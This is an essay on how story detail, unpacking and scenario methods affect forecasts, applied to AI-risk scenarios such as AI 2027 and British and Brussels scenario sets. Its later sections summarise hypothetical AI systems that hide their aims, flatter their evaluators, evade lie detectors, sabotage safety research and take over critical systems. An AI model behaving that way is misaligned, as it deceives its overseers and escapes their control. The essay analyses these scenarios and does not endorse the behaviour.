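The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer was the best-known critic of this research. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that people who choose the feminist bank teller have not broken any law of probability. Frequentists, who had dominated statistics since the nineteenth century, held that probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases, so it doesn't apply to a single event, such as whether Linda is a bank teller. Gigerenzer quoted the mathematician Richard von Mises, who thought probability theory had nothing to do with whether Germany would one day fight a war with Liberia.

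Most of the errors disappear when the question is about frequencies. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked people to rank statements about Linda by probability, the error rates were 91% and 83%. When he asked how many women like Linda, out of 100 or some other number, were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the rates fell to 22% and 17%. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar drop. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% of people gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% did.

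Gigerenzer's argument about the meaning of probability is a poor defence of AI forecasters. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event, and if single events have no probability, forecasts of a 90% and a 1% chance of ruin are both meaningless. People also commit the conjunction fallacy when no one mentions probability and money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never come up without the shorter one coming up too. Most of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens.

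His practical advice is more useful. A reader of the Juno story could imagine 100 histories that start from the present, then estimate in how many a system escapes from its developer, and in how many it escapes and goes on to run the grid. The reader will easily see that the second group is part of the first, so the two estimates will be consistent, though they are still guesses.

People may also have understood "probable" but taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to exclude this reading by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Or people might have been trying to be informative. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a forecast of 6–9% inflation can be more valuable than a forecast of 3–12%, although it is less likely to be right.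 They didn't think that trying to be informative explained their results, since people made the same mistake in bets and numerical estimates. But the value of a narrower forecast is a good reason to want some detail from a forecaster.

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, thought the word "and" caused the conjunction error. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, including friends who aren't colleagues. If people read "bank tellers and feminists" that way, they should expect more people to fit it than to fit "bank tellers" alone. Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig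 predicted that the error would disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward but hard to misread, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates from all four experiments.

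| Experiment | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one other category to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other categories to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was right in the experiments where people also had to estimate other categories, and Hertwig was right in the one where they didn't, which neither had expected. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that people could overcome it under some conditions. They agreed that other categories encourage people to compare, which makes the error more likely. But in the 2021 experiment people had no other categories to compare, and they made the error with both wordings.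 That experiment was by far the largest of the four experiments, so it counts heavily against Hertwig's explanation.

The same experiments included James, a rebellious former student from a bohemian family. In 2021, people did not expect more Republican artists than Republicans among men like him, and the results in 2001 were mixed. So adding a fitting detail doesn't always produce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they designed their problems to produce errors, and that the error rates don't show how common the mistake is in ordinary life. Marcus may be right that AI 2027 owes some of its appeal to this effect, but the Linda experiments can't show that any particular reader was influenced by it.

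### When a plausible detail is evidence

People also use details to judge how reliable a source is. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in 2003 that this can make it rational to believe a detailed report more than a bare one. *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2009) describes their model, in which a source is either reliable and reports only what is true, or unreliable and makes reports at random. The listener doesn't know which, but should trust the source more when it reports something the listener already had good reason to believe, and should therefore give more weight to the surprising things it reports.

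Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the source is reliable or unreliable, and that an unreliable source has a 50% chance of making any given report. The listener gives a surprising claim U a probability of 10% and an unrelated, likely claim L a probability of 90%. If the source reports only U, the probability of U rises to

0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 25%

If it reports both claims, the probability that both are true is

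0.09 × (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.09 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 33%

The 0.09 is the probability of both claims before the report, and 0.25 replaces 0.5 because an unreliable source would now have to make two reports by chance. The listener should believe the detailed report more than the bare one. This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the listener has heard different evidence in the two cases. Someone who has heard both reports should still give U alone a slightly higher probability, 34%, than the two claims together.

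Jarvstad and Hahn tested whether people reason this way. If they do, adding a second likely detail to a problem like Linda's should lead more of them to commit the fallacy. Jarvstad and Hahn gave 60 students versions of a similar problem, some with one likely detail and some with two, and 12 out of 20 committed the fallacy in each case. The groups were too small for this to be conclusive. In *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011), they reported three more experiments. People could work out how reliable a source was from how likely its statements were, but the model's main predictions about the fallacy failed again. Bovens and Hartmann have therefore probably not explained why people get the Linda problem wrong, though their argument about what a listener should believe could still be right.

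A detail in an AI scenario makes the rest more credible only when an ignorant author would probably have got that detail wrong. If a forecaster correctly describes how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, a reader who knows the subject has a reason to take the rest of the forecast more seriously. Northlight's Seattle office gives no such reason, since anyone could have made it up. If an unreliable source always includes the likely claim because it sounds good, the probability that both claims are true falls to 23%, below the 25% for the bare report. Most details in a scenario about 2032 can't be checked yet, so a reader who wants to know whether the author is well informed should look mainly at the scenario's claims about the present.

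### Listing the ways it could happen

Adding a condition to an outcome narrows it, but an author can list the ways an outcome could come about without narrowing it. For example, "death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, yet people tend to think the longer description is more probable.

Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory on this in *Support Theory* (1994), proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out what a possibility includes, which they called unpacking, generally raises its judged probability. Spelling out the alternatives lowers it. When people judge several alternatives separately, the probabilities often add up to more than 100%.

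When people change an estimate after unpacking an event into the ways it could happen, the change might be an improvement, unlike the mistake about Linda. In one test, 32 men with experience of planning searches for missing people estimated the chance that someone had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave higher estimates than those who considered ways the person could still be inside it. Both groups were estimating the same chance, so at least one group was too high or too low, but we can't tell from the experiment which. The list of ways out helped the planners if they would otherwise have forgotten some of them.

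Someone who hears specific ways AI could take over, such as hacking, using biological weapons or manipulating people, will probably think a takeover more likely. The same person would probably think it less likely after hearing that developers might spot the danger in testing, that early failures might frighten governments into acting, or that the AI might not aim to take over. An author who lists only one side can move readers towards that side without telling them anything false. Listing both sides in similar detail would be fairer.

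Unpacking an event into specific cases doesn't always raise people's estimate of its probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical cases made no difference, and that listing unusual ones made the whole category seem less likely. Students thought "death from a natural cause" more probable than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. The paper's explanation is that longer descriptions are more complex and so harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

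An earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman helps to reconcile these seemingly contradictory results. They described a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible findings by probability. Students ranked "he killed one of his employees" as less probable than "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive makes an act seem more probable when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself and doesn't immediately come to mind. Adding an obvious detail therefore has little effect, and adding a strange one can make the whole claim seem less plausible.

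This matters for anyone who gives an example of an AI takeover. A listener who had never thought about how an AI could earn money online may become more worried after hearing how. But if the example is microscopic robots that kill everyone at once, a sceptical listener may become less worried than if they had heard no example, even if the forecaster meant it as one possibility among many.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, a book on almost twenty years of political and economic forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried unpacking on experts forecasting real events. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, summarises an exercise about whether Canada would break up, from around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. When the experts answered the simple question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then had them estimate the probabilities of many separate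 scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. Those probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

The experts who usually forecast best were the worst at this. Tetlock called them "foxes" because they drew on many ideas and saw the case for opposing outcomes, while "hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. When the experts then had to adjust their figures to add up to 1, the foxes didn't return to their initial estimates, and their forecasts ended up no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. The foxes were probably too good at seeing how each scenario could come true.

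Nobody has shown that AI forecasters make errors of this size. But Tetlock's result suggests that a thoughtful person who writes out many routes to takeover, or to humanity staying safe, will find each of them too believable. Adjusting the probabilities to add up to 100% makes them consistent, but may not correct the distorted judgement behind them. A forecaster would do well to estimate the probability of the outcome before writing out the routes, and to abandon that estimate only for a good reason.

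### What explaining does to the person who explains

Tetlock's experts judged scenarios that someone else had laid out. Forecasters who are required to give a mechanism have to produce one themselves, and that can affect their judgement differently.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work much better than they do. Participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, wrote a step-by-step explanation of how one works, and then gave lower ratings when asked again. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films, so people seem to be especially overconfident about mechanisms.

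Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied this to politics in 2013. They asked Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterwards, people rated their own understanding lower and their opinions became more moderate. Asking people to list reasons for their opinions did not moderate those opinions. This would be a strong argument for requiring confident forecasters to explain mechanisms, because their confidence should fall when they discover how little they can explain.

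However, only half of the finding held up when Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the key experiments with larger samples, in a study published in 2021. People again said that they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions were no more moderate. So asking forecasters for a mechanism will probably show them gaps in their understanding, but there is little reason to think that this alone will change their forecasts. Sceptics can be asked for a mechanism too. Someone who is sure that people would stop a dangerous AI could try to write down who would notice it, what they would do next and why that would work.

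These experiments measured how well people thought they understood something and how extreme their opinions were, but not whether explaining it made their forecasts more accurate.

### A trial of scenario training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) measured forecasters' accuracy in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. University teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, which began in September 2011, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also randomly decided whether each volunteer would work alone, work alone but see how others' forecasts were distributed, or work in a team.

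The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to predict too much change or to give probabilities that added up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to look at how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence.

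They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. The table gives average scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

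| How people worked | When they made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone | Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
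| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams | Last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Across all questions, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was large. Scenario training helped most in the first week, when people had the least information, and made almost no difference in the middle weeks. This is mildly encouraging for using it on distant events, where forecasters always have little information. But probability training did at least as well in every row, and the researchers dropped scenario training from the second year.

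Who was forecasting mattered much more. In the second year the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters into teams of their own, and these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 in the first week, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with probability training. They also updated their forecasts more often, making almost eight predictions per question, while ordinary teams made fewer than two.

The trial is the best evidence that learning to construct scenarios can improve forecasts, but its conditions were quite different from those of AI 2027. Its questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and people could learn from their scores, whereas a forecaster who predicts the 2030s gets little feedback for years. The training also covered more than storytelling. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes it as a process that included exploring assumptions, identifying what drives events, considering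 the best and worst cases, and making the probabilities add up to 100%. It is therefore possible that most of the improvement came from the probability rules and very little from the stories.

Almost everyone in the tournament misjudged a question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, the South Korean coast guard caught a Chinese fisherman fishing illegally, and he stabbed an officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams did even worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Probably no one would have written a scenario with that stabbing in September, but the initial 20% allowed for it because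 it covered every kind of deadly clash, including kinds no one had imagined.

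## What have scenario planners concluded about detail?

Few scenario planners would have tried to foresee that stabbing. They write scenarios mainly to prepare people for several possible futures. The best known of them concluded in the 1970s that understanding what people want and what limits them matters more than getting the dates and figures right. Planners still disagree about whether to say how likely each scenario is.

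### What Shell's planners learned

Herman Kahn wrote his hypothetical histories at RAND, a research institute that worked for the American military. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business in the 1970s. Pierre Wack, who co-led this work, told "plausible stories" about the world Shell might face, according to Harvard Business Review (2013).

*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how a planning team learned by trial and error what to include in a scenario. In a first experiment in France, the planners built four scenarios from two uncertainties: how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would open up the oil market. They soon realised that describing each scenario in as much detail as a normal company plan would almost quadruple their work. The scenarios also gave managers nothing to act on. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range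 of futures, and each scenario was consistent, but top managers still couldn't tell what to do with them.

So the planners studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. They expected Iran's reserves to start shrinking, so it would have reason to want higher prices instead of higher production. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend all the money it would earn from rapid production. No country had both ample reserves and a strong need for the revenue. The planners concluded that oil would become scarce and expensive whatever else happened, although they couldn't say when. Wack compared this to heavy rain in the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict a flood downstream within days.

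In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios. Three included a disruption to the oil supply, which the planners expected in 1975 but which came in autumn 1973. The others explored what would have to happen for supplies to stay sufficient, as most of Shell's managers assumed they would. The planners called one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. First, Shell would have to find enough new oil in every region at once, although its own exploration staff gave each region only a 30% chance. Second, the producing countries would have to use up their reserves as fast as their customers liked. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because there would be no spare capacity.

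According to Wack, top managers paid attention mainly because scenarios like this one undermined what they already believed. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the warning at first.

This is a success story told by the man who ran the team, so it is weak evidence that scenarios usually work, but it shows which details were useful. The planners got the year wrong, which did limited damage because they had also asked managers to prepare for a shock before, during or after an economic downturn. If they had misjudged what Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted, the whole warning would have been wrong.

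### Plausible or probable?

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a recent overview of the field, explains that planners usually write a small set of contrasting scenarios, partly to counter narrow thinking and overconfidence. Managers could easily mistake a single scenario for a forecast, but they can also have too many to think about. Wack later decided that six had been far too many.

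In the most common method, planners list the forces that affect an issue and draw diagrams of how these forces influence one another. For each diagram, they choose two extreme but plausible outcomes. They then take the two diagrams whose outcomes matter most and are most uncertain, and write a story explaining how each of the four combinations of outcomes comes about. Each story must also be internally consistent, meaning that all its parts could be true together. A future in which every country has banned AI and half of all workers have lost their jobs to it would fail this test.

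Scenario planners usually don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. Probabilities have to add up to 100% over a complete list of outcomes, and many planners think nobody can write such a list for the distant future. They also worry that people asked what is probable will think only about what has happened before. A scenario with many details will have a tiny probability anyway, which is little use to a manager.

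*Understanding “plausibility”* (2019) points out that planners don't agree on what "plausible" means. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) suggests that a scenario is plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", but someone still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient. Chermack and colleagues describe how planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, and many of them thought it unrealistic that companies would fly people into space. Companies now do this for NASA. When the leaders judged plausibility, they were really judging probability, and they judged it badly. Their judgement was harder to challenge because nobody had put a number on it.

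In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, made the strongest case against the usual practice of writing detailed storylines. They pointed out that long-range energy projections had been systematically overconfident, and argued that detailed storylines were likely to make this worse. Detail, they argued, makes a story seem more probable and makes it harder for people to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. So a few vivid stories may leave people considering a narrower range of futures than before. Morgan also complained that hardly anyone had used most of the detail in a well-known set of climate storylines, because most climate modellers needed only plausible figures for future emissions.

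Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, are more sympathetic to plausibility, but they think planners should look for ways to combine it with probability instead of having to choose between them. For example, a planner could write the stories without probabilities and separately estimate the chance of each broad outcome, such as an oil shortage within ten years. This would avoid giving the stories false precision, and managers would still know which dangers to take most seriously.

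*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the word "plausible" broadens people's thinking. It adapted a test that Schoemaker used in 1993, in which people gave a range for some future quantity before and after a scenario exercise. The researchers showed 264 people diagrams of what drives British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, then asked for a high and a low future value. They asked some people for "probable" values, others for "plausible" ones and the rest for "surprising" ones.

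For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between the first two was only just statistically significant, and they did not differ significantly for COVID-19 deaths. "Surprising" produced wider ranges on both topics. Planners who want people to consider extreme futures should therefore probably ask for surprising ones, though a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate.

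Adding more causes and links to the diagrams made no significant difference to the ranges, so the experiment doesn't support the fear that causal detail narrows people's thinking. But the participants saw diagrams with both a high and a low outcome, which is very different from reading one gripping story, and probably few of them were experts. Morgan and Keith could still be right about scenarios like AI 2027.

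### How the British government built five AI futures

The Government Office for Science chose its 2026 scenarios for plausibility rather than probability. It began with six "critical uncertainties", unresolved questions that matter a great deal for the future of AI: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces and how far countries cooperate.

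The Office then described the two ends of a scale for each uncertainty and numbered the scale from 1 to 5. For security, 1 means that AI systems often evade human control, and 5 means that they do what people intend. Both ends have to be plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

Six scales with five points each allow 15,625 combinations, which is too many to plan for. For its 2023 set, the Office used five uncertainties and considered only the two ends of each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that were most varied and informative. In 2026 the Office kept the same basic approach but updated the set using new research and workshops. It also added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities.

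Finally, the Office wrote a narrative for each combination. The table compares two of them.

| Uncertainty | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3: AI can do most of the tasks a remote worker does. | 5: AI is better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Distribution and access | 1: Two American companies develop the leading systems. | 2: An American public–private partnership controls the best systems. |
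| Security | 4: AI systems generally do what people intend. | 1: The leading system has hidden aims and controls critical systems. |
| Adoption | 5: Economic pressure spreads AI through businesses and public services. | 4: An arms race speeds up adoption, including in critical systems. |
| Labour displacement | 4: Unemployment reaches the level of a recession. | 5: Unemployment goes above that level. |
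| Global cooperation | 1: Many countries depend on foreign technology. | 1: The arms race is as tense as the Cold War. |

The narratives mostly describe the world in 2030, with one passage for each uncertainty. Take-Off does include some causes. The leading system picks up its aims by accident during training, and people dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race. But the scenario describes few of the events between training and the system's control of critical infrastructure, and it mentions an existential threat only as a possibility after 2030.

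Broad scenarios are enough for many of the officials who use them. For a hospital planner, whether AI can do a radiologist's job in 2030 matters much more than which company built it. The Office kept the scenarios broad so that departments could add their own detail. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, took three of the five, assumed that AI would be highly capable, and worked out what each would mean for patients, staff and care services.

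The lack of probabilities is a bigger problem. The Office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, but in one of its five scenarios, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level. The Office apparently thinks this scenario is less likely than some of the others, but an official can't tell whether its chance is 30% or 3%. The difference would matter a lot to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for it.

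### The same method with more story

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method in 2025 but wrote much more detailed scenarios. Its staff started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These have 512 possible sets of answers. The staff threw out the sets they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. After several rounds of comments from experts, they had five scenarios with two endings each. They considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

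The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells each scenario as a sequence of dated events, with invented companies. Its Take-off scenario, like the similarly named British one, includes an AI system that hides its aims, but it explains much more fully why nobody stops the system. The systems learn to flatter the people who judge them because training rewards it. A company called FrontierAI builds lie detectors, but these rely on older models that may be deceptive themselves. Researchers who ask questions get poor performance reviews, and the company's managers are in too much of a hurry to listen.

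A sceptic can dispute each of these steps. Someone who expects developers to have reliable lie detectors by then knows exactly where they disagree with the story. The British version is harder to argue with, because it mainly describes a system that is skilled at deception and whose reasoning is too opaque to check. The story's company names and most of its dates, though, are only circumstantial.

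The paired endings use detail particularly well. In the Plateau scenario, progress slows until early 2027, when FrontierAI gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors lose interest, and people gradually learn to use the AI they have. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar system for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards and attack businesses around the world. Because the two endings share a beginning, readers can see how much depends on the result of that one training run.

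But readers could also draw the wrong lesson from the set. The Centre left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That is a sensible choice for testing policies, but someone who reads all five scenarios and sees free, powerful AI lead to trouble might easily conclude that it usually would. Morgan and Keith feared something close to this. A sentence beside the scenarios saying what was left out, and how likely it was, would help to prevent it.

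### Writing a story to test a plan

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposed using scenarios to test a single plan, rather than to explore a range of futures as scenario planning does. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a plan for managing advanced AI to write at least one plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. Wack's team had done something similar when they wrote out the three miracles that Shell's existing strategy required.

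The group expects the exercise to expose six kinds of weakness. Some proposals are what it calls "applause lights", which appeal to values nobody objects to but have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational AI development may discover when they try to write the story that they have no idea who would do what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work, it may soon learn the jobs that office workers retrain for. A third kind of proposal stops too early. Many people want America to reach human-level AI before China, and the group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with its lead before China caught up.

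Plans can also assume that people will act against their own interests for no apparent reason. For instance, a plan might overlook that countries that sign a treaty to slow down AI may look for ways to cheat. The group suggests asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story is doing what serves them best. One commenter objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The group had partly anticipated this by allowing people in a story to act against their interests if the author explains why.

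The fifth weakness is inconsistency, which the group illustrated with an example from its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The group then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for this didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its views on what governments should do first. This is better evidence for the method than the other examples, which are simplified proposals that the group made up or summarised to criticise them.

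Lastly, a proposal may miss the main problem. Making AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little in AI 2027, where the crucial decision is whether a company should keep using a system it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The group accepts that liability might work well in other futures, or as part of a larger package. It would then be useful to argue about which future is more likely.

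The group compares this to bidding for a construction contract. A firm has to submit a blueprint, a budget and calculations showing that the building will stand up. Nobody would award the contract just because a firm had submitted these, but it is reasonable to reject a firm that hasn't. The comparison makes scenarios seem somewhat easier to check than they are, because engineers can check a blueprint against well-tested physics and thousands of earlier buildings, while readers can check an AI scenario only against their own sense of what is plausible.

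The group also acknowledges four drawbacks. Readers may fixate on specifics, because a story doesn't show which details matter or how confident the author is in each. The group notes that it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". A busy official can read a list of principles much faster than a story. Authors may become more confident after writing a story even though they have skipped the parts they don't understand. They may also become too attached to one future, so the group recommends policies that would also work in many others.

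The group agrees that passing the test isn't sufficient for a policy to be good. Retraining could pass in the British government's Slow Burn scenario, where AI progress stalls and few people lose their jobs, but fail badly in Take-Off. A story about a policy also needs a second story about what would have happened without it. Otherwise, the policy may get credit for a good outcome that was coming anyway.

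Whether a policy must pass this test depends on what counts as failing. If there is no plausible course of events in which a policy helps, nobody should adopt it. But a person may fail to write such a story for a good policy because they lack imagination or know too little about how governments work. The test is also hard to apply to some policies, such as government funding for basic research into how AI systems work. The government can't say what the researchers will discover, and an author who invents a discovery for the story has shown very little.

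The test is therefore most useful for grand plans, such as a treaty between rival powers, which can work only if particular people do particular things in roughly the right order. Readers can reasonably expect anyone who proposes such a plan to write the story, and be suspicious if they can't. The group says that even one page is better than nothing, but that more detail is better. More detail does help if it explains why China would sign the treaty and what would happen if it cheated, but not if it only adds the date of the signing ceremony.

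## How have detailed AI scenarios fared against events?

Once the years a scenario covers have passed, readers can compare it with what happened instead of relying on their own sense of what is plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, published an AI scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It ran through 2026.

### A forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, starting with 2022 and writing each later year as if his account of the previous ones had come true. He worked forwards because most authors choose an ending first and then arrange events to reach it. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a scenario they had written in 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

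*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with him and calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, a struggle between America and China over chips, and a wave of hype in 2023. For 2025 he wrote that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. For 2026 he predicted that AI assistants would finally be useful for serious work. Some of his timing was off. He put the struggle over chips in 2024, but it began in 2022, and he thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, when it was getting worse.

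In "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in about 2025, but he was wrong about how companies would train them. He expected companies to train language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, but they used problems in maths, coding and web research. He was right about the broader mechanism, because companies did combine language models with the trial-and-error training that had produced the game-playing AIs of the 2010s. If he had predicted only that, he would have made no mistake, so whether a forecaster gets the mechanism right can depend on how much detail they give.

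Kokotajlo's worst miss was on propaganda. He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate territories by 2026, including one each for the Western left and right. Nothing on that scale happened. He still thinks the techniques would work, and he isn't sure how much companies and governments use them. He suspects he misjudged what technology companies wanted, because many seemed keen to steer political discussion in 2021, but doing so then became "uncool". Unlike Shell's planners, who got the year of the oil shock wrong but understood what the oil producers wanted, Kokotajlo got many of the years right but was wrong about a whole strand of his story, perhaps because he misread a few companies.

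This record is impressive, but he and a friendly interviewer graded it. It is also weak evidence about detailed scenarios in general, because few people would still be reading a 2021 scenario that had turned out badly wrong.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo used much the same method for AI 2027, which he and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

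In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. China steals its best model in early 2027, and during that year OpenBrain goes from AI that can do all its programming to superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety research, someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company managers votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI gives its successors its own aims, gradually takes over running the economy, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

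The authors wrote the race ending first and say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2026) that they added the second to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They also tried for a while to write a good ending in which people had much more time to make the AI safe, but couldn't make one seem realistic. An author can learn from writing a scenario that an outcome is hard to make plausible, although the difficulty might reflect the limits of their imagination as well as those of politics.

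The year in the title of AI 2027 was the one its authors considered most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived, were generally somewhat later. The median falls after the most likely year when a forecaster thinks that AI could arrive soon but could also take decades. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030.

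Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027* gives two reasons for not moving the story to match: 2027 was still his most likely year, and changing it would have been "annoying". Lifland also told Filan that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. Changing the date of a long story means rewriting it, which takes much longer than changing a number. Readers misunderstood the date often enough that the authors added a note about it in November 2025.

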